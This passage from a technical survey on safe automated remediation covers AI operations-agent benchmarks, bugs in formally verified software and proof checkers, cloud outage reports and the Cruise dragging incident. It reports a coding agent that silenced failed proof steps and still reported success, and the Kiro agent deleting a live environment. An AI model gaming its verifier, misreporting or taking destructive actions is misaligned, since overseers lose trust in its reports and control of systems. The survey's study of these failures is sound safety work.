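Some newer designs place tighter limits on the repairs an agent may carry out. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that tries each repair on a copy of the service first. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) also allows the system to do nothing, since a wrong repair can do more harm than the fault. In *ARBITER* (2026), a controller correctly rolled back a faulty release in all ten test runs. Under the same conditions, an ordinary autoscaler, which adds copies of a program under load, added as many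 as it could in five runs and did nothing in the other five. Rollback was the right repair every time, so the test does not show whether the controller would avoid rolling back when that was the wrong repair.

Most tests inject one problem and wait for the agent to finish. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes, and the agents could act every two minutes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults in time.

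With the model Kimi K2.5, four of the methods caused users 24 to 50 percent more failed or slow requests than taking no action, while with GPT-5.6 Luna the same four reduced them by 6 to 23 percent. Each figure averages only three runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. No agent attempted an operation on the forbidden list, such as deleting the whole test environment, so a gate that blocked only those operations would have had no effect.

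The schedule was deliberately harsher than a normal hour of operations, and each run had a budget of less than $8. Still, the experiment showed that trial and error can use up the time available for a repair, which a test without a deadline would not reveal. In one run, Claude Code found the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a change that the harness rejected. When it rolled back the faulty release, only two minutes of the fault remained, which was too little time for the repair to take effect.

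## Audits of software that had been proved correct

Besides injecting faults, researchers have searched for unknown bugs in programs that already had machine-checked proofs of correctness. Such a bug means that one of the proof's assumptions was false or that the proof didn't cover something, and the bug's location usually shows which. None of the audited programs is a circuit breaker, but their proofs rest on the same kinds of assumptions as a breaker's would.

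### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, and its developers had proved correct the protocol that the servers use to coordinate. The researchers read the code and built a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious system errors. They also checked each system for bugs found in the other two and for known bugs from unverified systems.

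They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the proved part and the operating system | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang; the other two gave wrong results |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could make unverified programs appear verified; one stopped the prover from running |
| Specifications | 2 | An incorrect program could pass |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

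One of the 11 bugs was in the code that restarts a Verdi server after a crash. Verdi saves a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events and logs later events separately.

1. A server crashes and restarts.
2. It tries to open its snapshot, but the operating system returns a temporary error, such as too many open files.
3. The recovery code treats any such error as proof that no snapshot exists, which would be true only of a server that crashed before its first 1,000 events.
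4. The server answers clients as if the earlier operations had never happened, and may later overwrite the good snapshot.

A breaker that saved its state this way could restart closed in the middle of an outage.

The main specification bug was in IronFleet. A client may repeat a request because the reply got lost, as with the payment that timed out. IronFleet recognizes the duplicate and carries out the request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification, even though a payment service built on it could pay twice. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correct behavior did not include this guarantee, and they added a comment to say so.

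The most serious tool failure combined two bugs in IronFleet's verification software:

1. The package contained a 64-bit copy of the solver Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed when it started.
2. The verifier, Dafny, printed a summary with no errors, because it did not count the crash as one. It then printed a second message that the prover had died.
3. The build program stopped reading after the summary.
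4. It reported success and built the program, even if the program contained a statement that was plainly false.

This check failed open. The fix was to look for the crash message first.

One bug in the group of 11 was in code that the proof did cover. When a Verdi server falls more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader has to list everything that server missed. The function that builds the list makes a nested call for each entry, so a list that long exhausts the memory available for nested calls and crashes the leader. The recovering server could then crash each new leader in turn. The function is logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

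### A verified compiler

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers over three years with random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong.

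"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. It also reported tests of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, which found six bugs in its unverified front end that produced wrong programs without warning. In one, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than a value that was always 0 or 1, because CompCert mishandled the sign.

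Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserves memory stores the amount in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold numbers below −32,768, but the description omitted this limit. CompCert therefore produced an instruction with −44,432 in that field. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were in the middle stage, which rewrites a program to run faster. CompCert's proof covers its middle stage, and Yang and colleagues found no bugs in it. After CompCert's developer extended the proof to part of the front end, about six years of processor time spent testing a development version revealed no incorrectly compiled programs. The random test programs did not use strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so the result does not cover those features.

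### Proved code written by AI agents

In early 2026, ten AI agents used Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to write a file compression program called lean-zip and prove it correct. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. That theorem would also hold if the compression and decompression functions both copied the data unchanged, so a user needs further theorems or tests to know that lean-zip's files work with other software.

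The audit *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* removed the proofs and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing would not know the code was verified. The agent ran about 106 million tests in 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses:

1. A 156-byte ZIP file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of compressed data.
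2. Lean-zip's archive parser, which has no proof, does not compare this number with the size of the file.
3. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The sum does not fit in 64 bits, so it wraps around to 23.
4. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read the claimed amount into them, which can overwrite other data in memory.

If the size stated in the file is somewhat smaller, the program runs out of memory and stops. These tests mainly detect crashes and memory errors. They are weaker evidence that the decompressed data is always right, so a user relies on the theorem for that.

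### Mistakes in the proof checkers

A flaw in a proof checker can make a false theorem look proved. If the flaw lets someone prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, they can then prove any statement, including that a faulty breaker is safe.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Lean accepted it because its kernel, the small program that checks every proof, skipped a check on one part of certain definitions. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same flaw to prove 0 = 1 with the strictest checking turned on. Patrick Hulin had discovered another such flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was fixed three days before Kumar's publication (Lean, 2026).

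The false disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. Brossard took this as evidence that a second checker was not enough against this flaw. In passages that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers reply that the proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and that nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. An up-to-date nanoda would therefore have rejected the proof. This is a reasonably good defense of independent checking, but separate programmers can make the same mistake. In August, Lean's developers fixed a different flaw and reported that nanoda had also accepted the resulting false proof.

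Lean's release of August 10 lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July. By mid-September, the Lean project had fixed three more flaws that allowed a false proof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found those three with the company's internal models. One involved a 32-bit counter in the runtime that wraps around after about 4.3 billion references to the same object. All three need deliberately constructed input, so a developer is very unlikely to trigger them by accident.

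That is less reassuring when an AI agent writes the proof. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) argues that an agent rewarded for passing a verifier has a strong incentive to find such flaws. He cites a coding agent that used an assumption to silence failed proof steps and still reported success.

Compiled code can also disagree with its own logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that one of Lean's text functions, given an enormous starting position, should return nothing by its definition but returned the whole text when compiled. The security company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The trick works only in proofs that rely on compiled code, and Lean lists that reliance among a proof's assumptions, so a careful reader could spot it.

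Philipp also found soundness defects in three other proof checkers and five solvers, including Z3. A solver with such a defect may report that no counterexample exists when one does. The theorem about the Unfireable Safety Kernel and the Dafny proof about PocketFlow both depend on such answers from Z3. The defects are a reason to check those answers separately, though they do not show that either result is wrong.

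Philipp has the solver write out its reasoning as a certificate, which a much simpler checker, itself proved correct, then examines. This worked for all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages. At first, the checker's proof covered its decision but not the line that reported it, a gap much like the one involving IronFleet's build program nine years earlier. When Philipp swapped the checker's two exit commands in testing, the altered program still passed verification and printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the choice of exit command.

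### Specifications that state the wrong thing

The audits of specifications found far higher error rates than the audits of proved code. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to examine CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming tasks with human-written specifications. They judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. The specifications tended to be too permissive, for example by leaving behavior on unusual inputs unspecified.

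Specifications that AI models write have similar problems. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix real software with proofs. An adversarial audit by another AI model rejected a third to a half of the specifications when the model's task was to write them, and nearly two thirds when the model worked end to end. During its development, a similar benchmark, *Vero* (2026), had two specifications for the same function that contradicted each other, so no program could have satisfied both.

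CLEVER's tasks are short exercises, and its specifications had less scrutiny than those of a system in use for years, so half is probably too high an estimate for a carefully reviewed breaker. But the proof checker gives no warning in either case.

### Processors that compute wrong results

A proof about source code assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes. Fonseca and colleagues list hardware among the things a verified system must rely on. A small share of processors have defects that make them return wrong results without an error message.

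*Cores that don't count* (2021) reported that Google finds a few such processor cores per several thousand machines. Alibaba's 2023 study of more than a million processors identified about 3.6 faulty ones per 10,000. Its tests caught many of them before they entered service, so the share among working servers should be lower. Engineers at Meta traced the loss of files after decompression to a single core. It computed the integer part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, and the program used results like this as file sizes.

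If a breaker ran on a faulty processor core, it could misjudge whether its cooldown had ended, even if its code had been proved correct. Repeating the calculation on the same core may give the same wrong answer, so the check has to run on a different core. The risk to a single breaker is small because few processors are faulty and many defects affect only particular instructions, but an operator with tens of thousands of servers has to expect some cases.

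### How far the evidence supports verification

Developers of verified systems can reply that most of these bugs lie outside what they proved. When Fonseca and colleagues reported that duplicated and lost messages broke Chapar's guarantees, its developers correctly answered that the guarantees hold if the network behaves as their model states. But Chapar sent its messages by a method that allows duplicates and losses, so its network did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

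Fonseca and colleagues offer a stronger defence. One programming mistake is enough to make ordinary code fail, but it can make proved code fail in a way the proof should exclude only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it. The audits support this well, since months of searching in the protocols, years of processor time on CompCert and about 106 million tests of lean-zip found no bugs of the kind the proofs ruled out.

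How much a proof improves a whole system depends on how much of the system it covers. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Only 12, about 2 percent, concerned the protocol, while roughly 70 percent concerned storage on a single machine or management tools. Proving the protocols alone would have left nearly all of those bugs in place, although a protocol bug may do more damage than most. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verification should be compared with other methods given the same resources. None of these audits makes that comparison.

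Another part of the defence is that the remaining bugs gather in a small area that engineers can test. In the three distributed systems, that area was typically a few hundred lines of code, and the researchers' testing tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. However, the researchers built the tools after finding the bugs, so the figure does not predict how many new ones the tools would catch. They also did not search the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, which partly explains why the bugs they found clustered at the edges of the proved code. The 2026 audits did find bugs in the cores of proof checkers.

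For breakers, the edges of the verified code are still the best place to start an audit. Several of the nine divergences in the Unfireable Safety Kernel were there, in the code that receives requests. A team can make the saved state unreadable during a restart and check that an open breaker stays open. It can also use deliberately broken versions like Soni's to check that the proof fails when a safeguard is disabled and that the build stops when the program is plainly wrong.

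## Incident reports from cloud services

After a large outage, a cloud company usually publishes a report on what failed and how its engineers fixed it. These reports describe faults that nobody thought to inject in a test, in systems far larger than a researcher could build. They show which faults occur, and therefore which assumptions a proof about similar software would depend on. They can't show how often proofs fail, because none of the operators discussed here says it had formally verified the logic that failed. They are also a biased sample, because when automatic recovery works there is no outage to report.

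In nearly all these cases, ordinary automation chose the actions, not an AI model. But an AI that operates a cloud service would rely on the same health checks, rollbacks and off-switches.

### A check that went out of date

Late on October 19, 2025, programs lost access to DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on this database service. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how automation keeps DynamoDB's DNS entries current. A planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three independent programs called enactors apply the plans, so that updates continue if one fails.

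Before an enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the entries one by one, and finally deletes plans much older than its own. That night, two enactors interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A checks its plan, starts work and runs into unusually long delays.
2. The planner produces many newer plans.
3. Enactor B applies one of the newest plans to every entry and begins its clean-up.
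4. A reaches DynamoDB's main entry and overwrites the new plan with its old one. Its check is by now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deletes A's plan because it is so old, which leaves the main entry empty.

The design worked only if the result of the check was still true when the update took effect. Ten threads got through the Resilience4j breaker at once because of the same gap between checking and acting.

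The automation could not repair the empty entry because deleting the plan in use had left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every enactor from applying a later plan. Running three enactors protects against one crashing, but not against a state that blocks all three. Engineers found the problem after 50 minutes and had manually restored the entries by 2:25 AM.

Two people outside AWS have since reproduced the race with model checkers. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modelled a planner and two enactors. After exploring about 23,000 states, the checker found a run in which a slow enactor installs plan 3 and a faster one then deletes it. Checking a simpler property, that the active plan must never be deleted, produced essentially the same run. The race disappears if the enactor performs the critical steps as one indivisible step.

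Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, asked ChatGPT to translate this model into TLA+. The translation treated an enactor's whole job as one step, so no race could occur. The race appeared only when Demirbas split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

Both reconstructions relied on AWS's report to know which programs interacted, that the check happened only once, and what had gone wrong. Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. An engineer modelling the system before the outage could easily have made the same simplification that ChatGPT did. But someone might well have written down the rule "never delete the active plan" in advance, and once the job is split into steps, the checker needs no hint about the timing. The reconstructions are good evidence that model checking can find this kind of bug with little effort, but not that it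 would have found this one before the outage.

On a mailing list for TLA+ users, Andrew Helwer doubted that anyone outside Amazon knew enough to reproduce the real bug. Another participant, Felipe, suggested that checking and updating in separate steps had worked for so long that nobody expected it to cause problems.

Neither model includes the inconsistent state that blocked later updates. In Younas's version, applying a newer plan makes the DNS entry valid again, so the system can recover without manual repair. Finding the part of the fault that required manual repair would take a more detailed model and a liveness property, such as □(entry empty → ◇ entry filled).

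### Overload that outlasts its cause

Restoring the DNS entries took 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost twelve more hours. Part of the delay was due to the program that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. The program holds a lease on each server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes, so leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to re-establish that its attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue, so it stayed fully occupied but made no progress.

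Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its original cause has gone. Retries can produce one in a simple system. Suppose a server receives 400 new requests per second and can process 1,000. A client that gets no reply within two seconds resends its request, up to three times. The server works through its queue in order, including requests whose senders have stopped waiting. The server then freezes for ten seconds and returns to full speed.

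| | Three retries allowed | One retry allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the queue after the freeze | 11,200 | 7,200 |
| Wait for a new request | 11.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Load while every attempt times out | 1,600 per second | 800 per second |
| Change in the queue | Grows by 600 per second | Shrinks by 200 per second |
| Result | Never recovers | Recovers in about half a minute |

With three retries, the server is healthy and busy, but every reply arrives too late to be useful. If *λ* is the rate of new requests, *r* the number of retries and *C* the server's capacity, the overload can sustain itself when

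*λ*(1 + *r*) > *C*

The trigger also has to be large enough. A one-second freeze would leave only 400 requests in the queue, and the server would answer all of them in time.

In the example, someone can empty the queue so that the server keeps up again, or the clients can stop calling, as they would if each had a breaker, and the server would clear its queue in about 11 seconds. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other measures before combining the two. At 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming work and restarting the lease managers, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

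A liveness proof for a circuit breaker usually assumes that the service eventually becomes healthy and stays healthy. In a metastable failure, this assumption can be false even after the fault is gone, because the clients' behavior keeps the service down.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, had a similar problem on August 17, 2026. The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, and about 20 percent of web and API requests failed at the peak (GitHub, 2026). According to ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*, it began when a helper program that runs alongside a service reached its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub's software should have started more copies, but its scaling policy checked the main service's limits, not the helper's. The failure spread until four load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, ran out of capacity.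 Retries made the overload worse. Pausing all four load balancers at once brought immediate, broad recovery.

GitHub had meanwhile moved some of the traffic to a second site in Northern Virginia. Client programs kept retrying failed requests there, and requests for the tokens that give access to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 to 70,000–100,000 per second. That service recovered more than four hours after most of the others, once GitHub had reduced the retries and blocked the responses that triggered them. The scaling policy had depended on the main service reaching its limits first, and moving the traffic depended on the second site being able to handle the retries as well as the original requests.

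GitHub's two accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. The first report blamed a misconfigured policy. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, found that report surprisingly quick and would have preferred GitHub to label it preliminary. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) followed three days later. In the passage quoted in Tsai's *GitHub Outage* (2026), the company denies that a code or configuration change was responsible and calls the outage a capacity failure. Monthly commits (saved changes to projects) had doubled since April. Both accounts can be true if the policy had been wrong for some time and growth exposed the error.

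Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who wrote about handling overload at Google, rejects the capacity explanation in a comment that Tsai also quotes. He argues that no system has infinite capacity, so the fault is a design that makes a system collapse when demand exceeds its capacity. An overloaded service should reject its least important requests, and clients should not retry them. The token traffic supports this view, since the roughly tenfold rise came from retries, and few companies keep ten times the capacity they need.

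The Indian Express' *GitHub traces 7-hour outage to critical infrastructure failure* reports that GitHub is introducing consistent retry limits and retry budgets, which cap retries as a share of normal traffic. With a budget of 10 percent, the load in the example could not exceed 440 requests per second, however many requests failed.

Retries can also bring an outage back. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a May 29 failure of the Azure OpenAI service, which gives Microsoft's cloud customers access to OpenAI's models. Engineers disabled a faulty component at 12:17 UTC, and the service began to recover. By 14:40 it was failing again because a trusted internal service was sending a flood of retries. Microsoft had not set a strict enough limit on that service's request rate, apparently because it assumed an internal client would not send too many requests.

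### Health checks that remove working servers

A failed health check is a trip signal for a single server, and the system responds by restarting the server or no longer sending it work. In the AWS outage, new virtual machines entered service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed health checks even though the machines were healthy. Results for the same machine could alternate between failing and passing. AWS reports that this switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered automatic failover, which took whole groups of servers out of use. Some applications then had too few servers for their traffic.

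At 9:36 AM, AWS engineers restored the service by turning off automatic failover, which had been tripping falsely. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove through failover.

On September 29, 2026, a health check in Microsoft's Sweden Central region did more damage than the original fault. An update cleared the stored data of an internal service, which then sent about 20 times the normal traffic to a backend that Azure OpenAI relies on. The backend's servers ran out of network connections. Their health check required a connection to a database, so servers that could not open one failed the check and restarted. Each restart left fewer servers to handle the same load. Microsoft found that the database was healthy, and adding servers and memory did not help. At 15:40 UTC, more than five and a half hours into the outage, engineers changed the check so that it no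 longer needed the database, and the service recovered within 18 minutes.

The check was based on the assumption that a server without a database connection was broken and that a restart would repair it. Restarting is a reasonable response to a fault inside a server, but it can't create more connections when the network has run out of them.

A health check can also pass too soon. The next day, Microsoft was updating pairs of gateways that connect customers' own networks to Azure. The check counted restarted gateways as healthy before they had loaded their routes, so the update moved on to the second gateway in a pair before the first was working. Some customers lost their connection because both gateways were down.

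The failure of AWS's support site during the October outage shows a third way to misread a signal. The site switched to another region as designed. It could bypass a system that supplies account data if that system returned an error. The system returned invalid data instead, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate users. Nygard's wrong web page also got past a check that looked only for errors.

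### When moving traffic spreads the fault

On November 12, 2026, many Microsoft 365 users lost access to their email for almost a day. The fault was in the gateways, the servers that pass traffic to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft had introduced a defect in a July fix. Under certain loads, the defect made parts of a program wait so long for one another that the whole server stopped responding.

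About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's automation had moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, onto the same gateways. Nearly 14 percent of the gateways' capacity was out of service for unrelated reasons. When North American traffic peaked, servers began to fail, and the system redirected their traffic to healthy ones.

Each failure in such a cascade increases the load on the servers still running. Suppose 100 servers each run at 60 percent of capacity. If 14 go offline, the others run at 70 percent. If 20 more fail, the other 66 run at 91 percent, and after another seven failures the load exceeds the remaining capacity. Microsoft's defect was worse because it could stop a server that was still below its nominal capacity. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the gateway servers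 in North America were unresponsive at the worst point.

Redirecting traffic relies on servers failing independently, so that a healthy server can safely take over a failed one's work. Here the work itself triggered the failure. Microsoft had a separate mechanism to keep trouble in one part of the network from reaching others, but according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026), it failed too, which made the outage global. Microsoft plans smaller failure zones and separate shares of gateway capacity. A cap on removing servers, like the one AWS is adding, would have helped little because these servers really had stopped, and a system in that position has to turn some traffic away.

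Recovery then led to the overload described earlier, as waiting traffic overwhelmed the returning servers and they stopped responding again. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the repair, restart it once more and put it back. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change made months before.

The outage also affected AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the connectors that let their models use Microsoft 365. Those failures were real, so a circuit breaker around an email tool would have tripped correctly.

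### A safety check that examined one device at a time

In Azure's outage of July 23, 2026, a safety check approved a dangerous action. Microsoft wanted to repair one optical network device in its West US region. A defect in the software that works out which devices a repair will affect expanded the list to every optical device connecting one data center to the outside. The check was supposed to confirm that at least one of the data center's two redundant paths would stay up. According to passages of Microsoft's final review quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), the check judged each device separately.

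If a repair removes path A, path B remains, and if it removes path B, path A remains. Each device on the list therefore passed. For a list *D*, the check established

∀*d* ∈ *D*: the data center stays connected without *d*

when it needed to establish that the data center stays connected without all of *D*. The two conditions agree when *D* contains a single device. Nobody had designed the check for a list covering a whole data center, because no valid repair would produce one. The faulty list exposed an error that had been harmless until then, and a proof that the check judged every device correctly would have been true.

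At 14:44 UTC, traffic into and out of Azure's West US region stopped. Automatic rollback detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but failed because it depended on the connection the fault had cut. The physical links still looked healthy, so engineers at first searched for a routing problem involving other networks. In *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, Barua (2026) reports that the successful rollback ran from 17:45 to 18:26. Of the 19 dependent services Barua's company tracked, 16 still had open incidents after Azure fully recovered.

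A recovery proof can easily omit this dependency. If the model includes a "roll back" step that is always available, the proof will show that the system recovers, but in the West US region the fault had disabled that step.

### A data file that stopped the traffic

Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for a large share of websites, had two outages within three weeks in late 2025. The first began with a file used by a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The file lists the traits, or features, that the model considers. An automated system rebuilds it every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

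*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The change caused the query that builds the bot model's feature file to return duplicate rows, which roughly doubled the file's size. Cloudflare's traffic software reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded that limit and caused an error that the code could not handle. On the newer version of the software, requests that depended on the bot model failed.

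The older version kept running without server errors but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots could have blocked real visitors.

Because only part of the database had received the change at first, the network could get either a good file or a bad one every five minutes. It recovered and then failed again, which led the team to suspect an attack. A probe from a half-open breaker would have succeeded during a good interval, wrongly indicating that the fault was fixed. At 14:24 UTC, engineers stopped the automatic updates and then restored an earlier file by hand. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

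Cloudflare had wrongly assumed that a file from its own system would always be valid. Prince says the company will now check such files as strictly as it checks data from users.

The second outage, on December 5, came from a hurried security measure. To protect its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used web framework, Cloudflare began inspecting more of each request. It released this change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount, so engineers turned the tool off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

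Cloudflare used an emergency off-switch to disable a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. Cloudflare (2025) confirms that it had never before applied the switch to a rule of this kind. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist, and crashed. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, the crashes affected customers who accounted for 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

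A previously unused path through the off-switch caused the second outage. The switch's designers had assumed that skipping a rule was safe, which was true for the kinds of rule they had skipped before. Cloudflare's report mentions four kinds of action (block, log, skip and execute). With the switch on or off, that makes eight combinations, fewer than the twelve cases of the breaker's decision function. A test of all eight would have included the one that crashed, but it would have caught the crash only if it ran the code that processes the results as well as the switch.

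### Gradual release and the last good settings

Two weeks after the second outage, Cloudflare (2025) described a company-wide repair program called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it finished in 2026. A new system called Snapstone packages a change to settings or data and releases it in stages. It monitors the network's health at each stage and rolls the change back automatically if something goes wrong. Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and updates to one of these services go first to customers on the free plan.

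If a server receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no earlier file is available, the bot model fails open and lets traffic through without a proper score. Other products fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none.

Falling back on old settings can be unsafe. A day-old list of bot features is only slightly worse than the current one, but an old list of authorized users may include someone the company has since dismissed. Old settings may also give an AI agent permissions its operator has just withdrawn. A "fail stale" rule therefore needs a limit on how old the settings may be.

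Cloudflare also uses its own security products to control access to its internal tools, so an outage of those products could lock out the engineers who need to fix it. It built backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 people in April 2026. The backup access addresses the kind of dependency that made Azure's rollback fail.

Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for these two faults because each appeared within minutes of a change. Similar measures only partly resolved an Azure outage. When Azure's gateways lost their routes on September 30, they tried to fetch new settings for about 30 minutes, then loaded their last good ones and restored the connections without human help. Microsoft needed almost four more hours to end the wider disruption.

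Staged release did not catch the Microsoft 365 defect. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that the July update was rolled out over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without trouble. The company's load tests had used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was less severe. Staged release can catch a fault only if it appears during the rollout, and this one required a combination of load and missing capacity that did not occur until November.

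A rollback can also look complete before it is. During an Azure outage on April 24, 2026, engineers restored an earlier version of a program in one zone of the East US region, and availability rose above 99 percent within an hour. Six hours later, the zone became unstable again. Microsoft discovered that the rollback had never reached some groups of servers. Its engineers had relied on a measure of recovery that did not show whether the rollback was complete.

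### An AI agent that deleted an environment

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS service had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the outage began when Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one region. It has since required a second person's review for access to live systems.

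The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can choose a destructive action and wrong permissions can let it take effect. Moon and Varshney's proof assumes the model could choose any action, so by that reasoning Amazon is right to look for the fault in the access controls. The failed assumption was that every destructive action would need someone's approval. But Amazon compares the incident with manual work, and a single incident can't show how often a person with the same permissions would have decided to delete the environment.

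The deletion succeeded, so a breaker that counts errors would not have tripped. A rule requiring the agent to be able to undo any failed repair would have blocked the deletion unless the agent could restore the environment exactly.

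## Accident and rescue records from vehicles and aircraft

Cloud engineers can often undo an outage, but when a vehicle's fallback goes wrong, people may be hurt within seconds. Vehicles also record their speed and sensor readings, so investigators can often work out whether the fallback did what its designers intended and whether that was safe.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a woman who had stopped in its lane while crossing against the signal, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and filed a redacted copy of the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched the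 woman.

| Time | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
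| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with the woman underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet | 0 mph |

The software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which it determined from where the sensors had last tracked the object. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

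A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. For this side impact, the software chose a less drastic response, which was to move to the outermost lane and stop there, away from traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the spot. In simplified form, the rule was

pull over ↔ side impact ∧ ¬(already in an acceptable place)

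Both inputs were wrong. If either had been right, the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback did what its designers had specified for a side impact, and it injured the woman further. Cruise has not published a formal proof of this logic, but a proof that the car always follows the rule would have held that night. Such a proof would have depended on two of the assumptions in the background section, that the trip signal is true and that the safe state is safe in that situation.

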